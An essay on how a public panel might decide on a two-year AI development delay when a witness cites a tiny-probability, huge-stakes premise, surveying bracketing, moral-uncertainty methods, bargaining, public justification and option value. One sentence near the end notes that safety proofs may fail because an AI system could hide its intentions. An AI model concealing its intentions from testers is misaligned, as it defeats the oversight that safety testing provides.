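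DiGiovanni has written a series of essays on what follows from unawareness. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* summarises his conclusion as the claim that our evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions do more good from an impartial perspective. The contest's organisers found no definitive critique of this claim and invited people to write one. Another essay, *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that even Mogensen understates the problem, because he leaves out unknown considerations and the question of what aliens would do with space that we left empty.

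Kollin and colleagues quote Greaves and MacAskill, who think that any reasonable probability function implies that work on AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, because attempts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help somebody build a bioweapon. These examples show that a policy can increase the risk it was meant to reduce, but they don't show that we can never tell which effect it will have. A panel that has studied a particular delay may reasonably believe it has some idea whether that delay would help.

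### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

In Mogensen's case, many people's instinct is to save the child and ignore the rest. Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues turn that instinct into a decision rule called *bracketing*. The rule sets aside the people, or the regions of space and time, for which nobody can say which option is better, and bases the decision on the others.

They offer two versions of bracketing. In the *bottom-up* version, you consider each beneficiary separately, drop those for whom the comparison is unclear, and add up the effects on the rest. In the *top-down* version, you look for the largest groups for which the total effect is clear. If the same option is better for all of these groups, you choose it.

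The panel can try both versions. The delay is better by 1 unit for people alive now, and worth between −100 and +100 units for the far future. The total is between −99 and +101, so it could be positive or negative. Under either version, the panel therefore sets the far future aside and imposes the delay. It doesn't need a threshold, a ceiling or an exact probability for either premise.

This depends on treating the far future as one beneficiary. Suppose instead that the two witnesses are talking about different groups of people. One group loses 10⁹ units if the first premise is true and the panel delays, and the other loses as much if the second premise is true and the panel does not delay.

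| Who counts | Value of the delay |
|---|---|
| People alive now | +1 |
| People alive now and the first witness's group | −999 |
| People alive now and the second witness's group | +901 to +1,101 |
| Everyone | −99 to +101 |

The second and third rows are now the largest groups with a clear result, and their results conflict, so top-down bracketing gives no verdict. Bottom-up bracketing doesn't help either. The effect on each group is clear when considered alone, so the panel drops nobody and returns to the last row. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better as units than individual people, partly because our choices affect who will exist. Using regions would restore the panel's verdict if both groups would live in the same one. But it is hard to see why the verdict should depend on where they live, since people, not regions, gain or lose.

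Bottom-up bracketing has a worse fault, which Kollin and colleagues show with an example that fits the panel's situation. Two distant worlds, A and B, depend on what kind of simulators exist, and the panel has no idea which kind that is.

| | First kind of simulator | Second kind of simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 for the living, 10 for A, 0 for B (total 11) | 1 for the living, 0 for A, 10 for B (total 11) |
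| No delay | 0 for the living, 0 for A, 20 for B (total 20) | 0 for the living, 20 for A, 0 for B (total 20) |

Nobody can say which option is better for A, or which is better for B. If the panel drops both, it considers only the living and imposes the delay. Yet rejecting the delay gives a higher total whichever simulators exist. Top-down bracketing avoids this mistake because the total for everyone is clear, which is why its inventors prefer it. The bottom-up version still has supporters. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an entry in the contest, presents it as a person-centred response to cluelessness.

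Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In this example, the panel has three options and can't tell which of two cases is real.

| | People alive now | Distant people, first case | Distant people, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Short delay | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| No delay | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The effect on distant people of choosing the long delay over the short one is unclear, so the ranking depends on the living, and the long delay ranks higher. The short delay ranks above no delay for the same reason. But no delay is clearly better than the long delay for distant people, and better in total in both cases, so it ranks above the long delay. This ranking is circular, so a trader could exploit someone who held it by charging for each exchange.

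Kollin and colleagues prevent this by adding a step for decisions made in stages. The panel first discards any plan that is worse than another workable plan under every probability function, which removes the long delay. It then applies bracketing to the remaining plans and chooses the short delay. They are less sure what to do when the panel could gather information that would change which effects it is clueless about. Their rule may not recommend gathering it, even when doing so seems obviously right.

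They expect bracketing to favour work with near-term benefits, because we usually know less about the far future. But AI also poses a near-term risk to everyone alive, and the panel may be unsure how a delay affects that risk. In the earlier example, the delay cut the risk of a 400-unit catastrophe by half a percentage point, a gain of 2 units, and lost 1 unit because medicine arrived late. If the delay might instead raise the risk by half a point, perhaps by letting a less careful country take the lead, its net value could be anywhere from −3 to +1. Bracketing sets aside people rather than effects, so the panel can't ignore the catastrophe and still count the medicine, since both affect the same people. It would then have to set aside most living people along with the far future. The exceptions might be people so ill that late medicine matters more to them than any change in the risk, and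 bottom-up bracketing would reject the delay for their sake alone.

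## Reaching a decision when the rules disagree

The panel can treat the witness's one-in-a-million loss in several ways, which lead to different rulings. If the panel maximises expected value with no limit on utility, the delay is worse by 999 units. If it limits utility to 1,000, or ignores probabilities below 10⁻⁵, the delay is better by about 1 unit. Each rule has serious problems, so a sensible panel won't be certain of any of them. Suppose it has 10% credence in unlimited expected value, 60% in bounded utility and 30% in ignoring small probabilities.

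Philosophers have mostly studied such cases as *moral uncertainty*, in which someone doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Their methods also work for rules about risk. "The Evidentialist's Wager" similarly used one of these methods to weigh two decision theories.

### Averaging the rules

The best-known method is *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for choosing it are according to a given theory. You multiply it by your credence in that theory, add up the results for all the theories, and choose the option with the highest total. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes someone who is one-third confident in Kant's ethics, which forbids lying, and two-thirds confident in utilitarianism, which favours a white lie to avoid a little awkwardness. By this method that person should tell the truth, because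 lying is a grave wrong if Kant is right, and honesty does very little harm if he isn't.

To apply the method, the panel needs a common scale on which 1 unit of checkable benefit counts the same under all three rules. The choiceworthiness of the delay, compared with no delay, is then

(0.1 × −999) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) ≈ −99.

The panel must reject the delay, although nine tenths of its credence is in rules that favour delaying. It could impose the delay only if its credence in unlimited expected value were below one in a thousand. If the witness multiplied the loss by 1,000, that threshold would fall to one in a million. The other rules were supposed to stop a tiny probability from deciding the matter, but they cannot do so if the panel has even a small credence in the rule they replace.

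Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, prove that whatever theories and options you start with, adding a theory in which you have as little credence as you like can settle the ranking if its stakes are high enough. In their example, a firefighting robot can save one person it sees in danger, or break down a door behind which there is an even chance of finding four people. It has 99% credence in a theory that values the door at −1 and the visible person at −2. It has 1% credence in a theory that forbids abandoning someone in plain danger and values the door at −10,000 and the visible person at −1,000. Weighted by credence, the door scores about −101 and the visible person about −12, so the robot saves the visible person even though the theory with 99% credence favors the door.

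The panel could also try limiting choiceworthiness. Under the earlier formula for bounded utility, the 10% credence stops determining the decision only if the limit is about 8 units or lower. A limit that low would remove most differences in stakes. A catastrophe of 400 units would count for 7.8, only slightly more than the 6.7 for one of 40.

The panel should also be unsure whether to use a limit at this level. If it averages over the versions with and without a limit, the version without one will again have the higher stakes. Baker notes that no one yet has a settled theory of what to do in that case.

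### Whether fanaticism wins anyway

Some people accept this result. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that anyone unsure about fanaticism should mostly behave like a fanatic. Suppose you think value is as likely to have a limit as not, and compare three prospects:

- A: 50,000 units if value has a limit.
- B: 10 billion units if value has no limit.
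- C: a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if value has no limit.

B seems better than A, an even chance of a large good, because 10 billion is far more than 50,000. For anyone who maximises expected value without a limit, C, a minute chance of infinite value, is better than B and therefore better than A.

The step from A to B assumes that a unit means the same thing whether or not value has a limit. One reader, Michael O'Connor, objected that we can't count value as we count apples, and that different theories need not share a scale. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument only needs one outcome under an unlimited theory to be clearly better than some outcome under a limited one. A defender of limits can still reject this weaker requirement. If value has a limit, 50,000 units may be close to the best that could ever happen, whereas 10 billion units is a negligible fraction of what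 could happen if value has no limit, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

The main defenders of averaging, MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, think that many theories share a scale. But a shared scale also causes trouble for fanatics. As Baker explains, for any theory there is another that agrees with it about every choice but on which everything matters, say, a million times more. We can hardly tell the two apart by evidence or argument. If the panel moved 1% of its credence to such a version of the small-probability rule, this would add 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 to the case for delay and outweigh the −99. A supporter of unlimited expected value could then add an exaggerated version of that rule too. The total would depend on which exaggerated theories the panel happens to include.

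Another idea is to rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of values across the options. With only two options, each theory's preference then counts in proportion to its credence, and the panel imposes the delay by 90 to 10. But the size of the stakes no longer matters in such a choice, and the reason for averaging was to take stakes into account.

### Favourites, trimmed means and medians

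The panel could follow the theory in which it has the most credence. That is bounded utility, so it would impose the delay. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result of this method depends on how you divide up the theories. If the panel splits its 60% evenly among ten possible limits on utility and its 30% evenly among ten possible thresholds, no version has more than 6%, and unlimited expected value has the most credence at 10%. The panel could avoid this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, since delay has 90% support however the theories are divided, but that method ignores the stakes.

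Szabo and colleagues compare two methods that pay some attention to stakes. One is the *trimmed mean*, which drops the theories that rate an option lowest and highest, up to a set amount of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If the panel trims 10%, it drops the −999 and the delay scores about +0.9. If it trims 5%, it can't drop a rule that has 10% of its credence, and the score returns to −99. In general, a trimmed mean resists exactly those theories whose credence is no higher than the trim.

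With a *median*, you use the middle rating, which has at most half of your credence above it and at most half below. The delay's median rating is about +1, compared with 0 for no delay. A theory with less than half of your credence cannot pull the median beyond the other theories' ratings, but a theory with more than half sets the median by itself, however much is at stake according to the others. Szabo and colleagues suspect that moderate trimming is the best compromise.

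An option can also have a higher median rating than one that most theories prefer, because each option's median is calculated separately. Suppose three equally credible theories rate a short delay at 1, 5 and 9 respectively, and a long delay at 2, 4 and 10. Two of the three theories favour the long delay, but the short delay has the higher median, 5 against 4.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that adjusting credences to the context can make some methods choose an option that every theory ranks below the alternative. A panel could run into this problem if it trusted unlimited expected value for ordinary choices but switched to another rule when a premise seemed strange. Suppose delay scores 10 and no delay scores 11 under one theory, while they score 1 and 2 under another. No delay scores higher under both. But if the panel used the first theory to judge delay and the second to judge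 no delay, it would compare 10 with 2 and impose the delay.

### A parliament of theories

Some philosophers replace averaging with negotiation. Bostrom (2009) described a *moral parliament*, "a kind of metaphor" he was developing with Ord. You imagine each moral theory sending delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and you do what the delegates would decide.

In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain believing that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives them a reason to bargain even with small groups. But you then carry out the option with the most votes, so an unpopular one can't win by luck. The parliament resists fanaticism because a theory's number of delegates doesn't depend on how high the stakes are under that theory.

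The panel's parliament might have 100 delegates: 10 for unlimited expected value, 60 for bounded utility and 30 for ignoring small probabilities. In a plain vote, 90 would support the delay, but they can offer the other 10 delegates safeguards against it becoming permanent. That risk caused the witness's loss in an earlier example, where a fixed end date with a ban on renewal cut the expected loss from 1,000 units to 10. Suppose these safeguards themselves cause a loss of a hundredth of a unit.

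| | Value to the 10 delegates | Value to the 90 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Delay without safeguards | −999 | About 1 |
| Dated delay | −9.01 | About 0.99 |
| No delay | 0 | 0 |
| No deal: a 90% chance of the delay without safeguards | −899 | About 0.9 |

Both groups prefer the dated delay to the lottery they expect if they don't make a deal, so they should agree on it.

The parliament's rules are still vague, and Newberry and Ord admit that completing them may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. The delegates' votes can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of them rank a long delay above a short one and a short one above none. Another third prefer a short delay, then none, then a long one, and the rest prefer none, then long, then short. Each option then loses to another by two to one. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism,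 since every approach must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with the Nash bargaining solution, which Treutlein suggested for distant civilisations. They measure each theory's gain over the *disagreement point*, the outcome if there is no agreement. They then raise each gain to the power of the credence in that theory and multiply the results, which gives likelier theories more influence.

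If the panel can only impose or reject the delay, and each theory's disagreement point is its own worst outcome, this formula gives a lottery with a 90% chance of delay. If the dated delay is also available, the formula selects that instead. On a scale from 0 for a theory's worst option to 1 for its best, the dated delay scores about 0.99 for both groups, and its product is also about 0.99, compared with 0.72 for the lottery.

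Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show that under a bargaining approach, multiplying one theory's stakes by any positive number leaves the choice unchanged, so the witness gains nothing by claiming a bigger loss. Their own version gives each theory a share of your resources to spend or trade. A donor who is 60% confident in one cause and 40% in another would split the money accordingly. Where the options can't be split, they consider holding a lottery or choosing the option most likely to win it. In a case where a 10% credence favours pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, one of the three finds a lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". A public panel could hardly defend a lottery over national policy, so it should choose the option most likely to win.

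Bargaining can still produce fanatical results, because the outcome depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that failing to agree would lead to a badly run delay that loses 100 units on checkable grounds. Under the rules with 90% of the credence, a breakdown would then be far worse than giving way. Under unlimited expected value, it would be only slightly worse than an ordinary delay, which already counts as a loss of about 1,000. If the options were an ordinary delay or none, the formula would select no delay outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that nothing in the world fixes the disagreement point, because theories don't really bargain.

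The outcome also depends on whether the theories bargain over one decision or several. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal confidence in two theories, one on which the donation matters much more and one on which the killing does. If she treats the decisions separately, the formula gives a coin toss for each. If she combines them, she follows each theory on the decision that matters more under it.

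Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider every plan they can decide on now. For Jenny, this covers both of her choices but not the rest of her life. This is a good answer, and it implies that the panel should settle the delay's length, end date and enforcement together.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a form of averaging, partly because their formula treats splitting a budget between two causes as no better than tossing a coin for all of it. The panel doesn't have to resolve that dispute, because the dated delay does nearly as well under averaging:

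(0.1 × −9.01) + (0.9 × 0.99) ≈ −0.01.

Slightly better safeguards would make the total positive. But setting an end date works only if the loss comes from a delay that never ends. If the premise were that simulators object to any two-year wait, an end date wouldn't help, and the panel would have to choose between averaging and the other rules.

### What a public body may act on

A person may stake their own savings on a premise nobody can check, but the panel's ruling binds companies, patients waiting for new medicine, and everyone exposed to the risks of AI. Szabo and colleagues treat a credence as the degree to which a society supports a theory, and they doubt a society would accept decisions that ignore its strongly held views. If credences mean this, averaging would let the tenth of the public who accept unlimited expected value overrule everyone else.

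Bostrom's timing paper counts everyone alive, but he has remarked that societies usually decide on a far narrower basis. He wrote that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia, and relatively little even to living people in other countries. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that nearly any politician would call human extinction a catastrophe even if everyone alive lived out a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on the current population and leave large debts to later generations. He is probably right about spending, but that doesn't settle how governments should behave.

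A better reason for restraint is *public justification*, the principle that people who hold power should give reasons that those subject to it can assess and contest. Most citizens can't check the science behind radiation limits, but independent experts can, and a serious mistake would eventually show up in the data. Nobody could catch a mistake about what simulators want. A supporter of unlimited expected value may reply that this principle can't be worth 1,000 units. But if that reply succeeded, any official who privately calculated that the stakes were high enough could overrule the public, including officials whose calculations supported the opposite policy. The panel should publish the witness's argument and let people debate it, but it shouldn't base a binding rule on it alone.

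A company has more freedom to slow itself down than to speed up. Anthropic didn't need the public to agree with its reasons before adopting a 14-day waiting period, and its rivals could keep working during the wait. A company that sped up because of an obscure premise would put people who reject that premise at additional risk.

The public can support the main proposals of 2026 without accepting any arcane premises. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to control the pace of AI development, which people can support even if they disagree about whether to use them. Amodei's case for slowing down rests on the time that alignment research needs, and the legislation he outlined relies on risk assessments, testing and audits, which outside experts can examine. His plan needs more justification than the letter, because an agency that can lengthen a waiting period needs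 a public standard for doing so. The panel can also justify an end date on ordinary grounds, since some past moratoriums have lasted much longer than intended.

### When waiting keeps options open

Delay looks like the cautious choice because the panel can still allow a launch later but can't undo one. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information, *option value*. Suppose a superintelligence has a 90% chance of being aligned, and launching it is worth 100 units if it is aligned and −400 if it isn't. Launching now is worth (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 400) = 50 units on average. If two years of tests would show whether it is aligned, the panel could allow the launch only if it was. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 units on average, before subtracting the harm from medicines arriving later. If the tests would reveal nothing, the panel would face the same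 gamble two years later.

The panel is unlikely to learn anything about simulators or distant aliens in two more years, so the option value of a delay comes almost entirely from what the panel could learn about AI.

Waiting can also remove options. A careful developer may lose its lead to a reckless one, or the moratorium may become permanent regardless of the test results. In the example, waiting is worse than launching if the chance of a permanent moratorium is above 44%. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, gives a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. That estimate isn't for a particular two-year delay, but the essay's historical examples are relevant to one. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, planned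 for three months, became part of a complete phase-out. A handful of cases can't show how often temporary moratoriums become permanent, and some bans last because people still want them.

The essay gives two reasons why a pause on AI might outlast its purpose. If companies have to prove that a system is safe, they may never succeed, because a system could hide its intentions. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, officials may keep putting off the end of the pause, because lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability. A very long pause would also need increasingly strict surveillance as training became cheaper.

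A delay with no end date continues until lawmakers repeal it, and Bostrom's example of the six-month moratorium suggests that enforcement agencies and hardened opinion may make repeal difficult. The panel should therefore write an end date into the rule, so that the delay ends unless lawmakers renew it. It should also set tests that a safe system could pass and have the inspectors' powers expire on the same day as the delay. A review after one year could shorten the delay.

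The German moratorium was also meant to be short, so an end date isn't a guarantee. A ban on renewal gives more protection but loses some option value, because tests might reveal a serious danger in the final month. The panel could then open a new inquiry, but it would have to make the case from the beginning, on published evidence.

### The whole procedure

| Step | On the panel's example |
|---|---|
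| 1. Weigh the checkable considerations, and record the answer before turning to the premise. | Delay is better by 1 unit. |
| 2. Write the argument out as a chain of claims, and ask what kind of delay it counts against. | It counts mainly against a delay that might never end. |
| 3. Ask for a positive reason to believe the premise, then give it a probability that allows for mistakes in the argument. | One in a million, with no evidence to rule out one in a billion, where delay breaks even. |
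| 4. Search equally hard for arguments on the other side. | An opposite premise with the same stakes would leave the decision to checkable considerations only if the two probabilities agreed to within a tenth of one per cent. |
| 5. Remove the least likely cases in which the decision makes a difference. | The verdict changes as soon as the panel removes the one-in-a-million case. |
| 6. Apply each rule for tiny probabilities. | −999 with unlimited expected value; about +1 with a limit of 1,000 or a threshold of 10⁻⁵. |
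| 7. Combine the rules in more than one way. | Averaging gives −99. The median and a plain vote favour delay. |
| 8. Look for an option that meets the objection. | A dated delay scores −9 with unlimited expected value and 0.99 with the other rules. Averaging gives about zero. |
| 9. Check that the reasons would stand in public without the premise. | They do. Past moratoriums justify the end date. |
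| 10. Decide, and state what would reopen the question. | The panel imposes a two-year delay with a fixed end date and a review after one year. |

Anyone certain of unlimited expected value should still vote against this ruling. The panel should reopen the question if the checkable case for delay no longer holds, if someone finds evidence for the premise, or if enforcement starts to look permanent.

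People can also use these steps to justify a conclusion they already hold. A company eager to launch may suddenly take up arguments about the cosmic host, and a campaigner who wants a halt may do the same with arguments about simulators that end worlds like ours. The panel can ask when the advocates first took the premise seriously and what else they have changed because of it. Suspicious answers are a reason to examine the argument more closely, but not to dismiss it, since someone may come to a good argument late.

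Simulators might abandon worlds where AI development stalls or end worlds where it moves too fast, so the panel should also treat a submission that mentions only one of these possibilities as incomplete. An easy test is to ask its author to write the best case for the opposite ruling.

The clearest sign of misuse may appear when the panel challenges the numbers. Suppose the panel cuts the probability from one in a million to one in a billion, and the witness then raises the loss to 10¹² units. The expected loss is 1,000 units again, which suggests that the witness chose the figure to get the ruling they wanted. The panel can guard against this by having witnesses state and justify the size of the loss before anyone discusses probabilities, and by accepting a higher figure later only if the witness gives a new reason for it.
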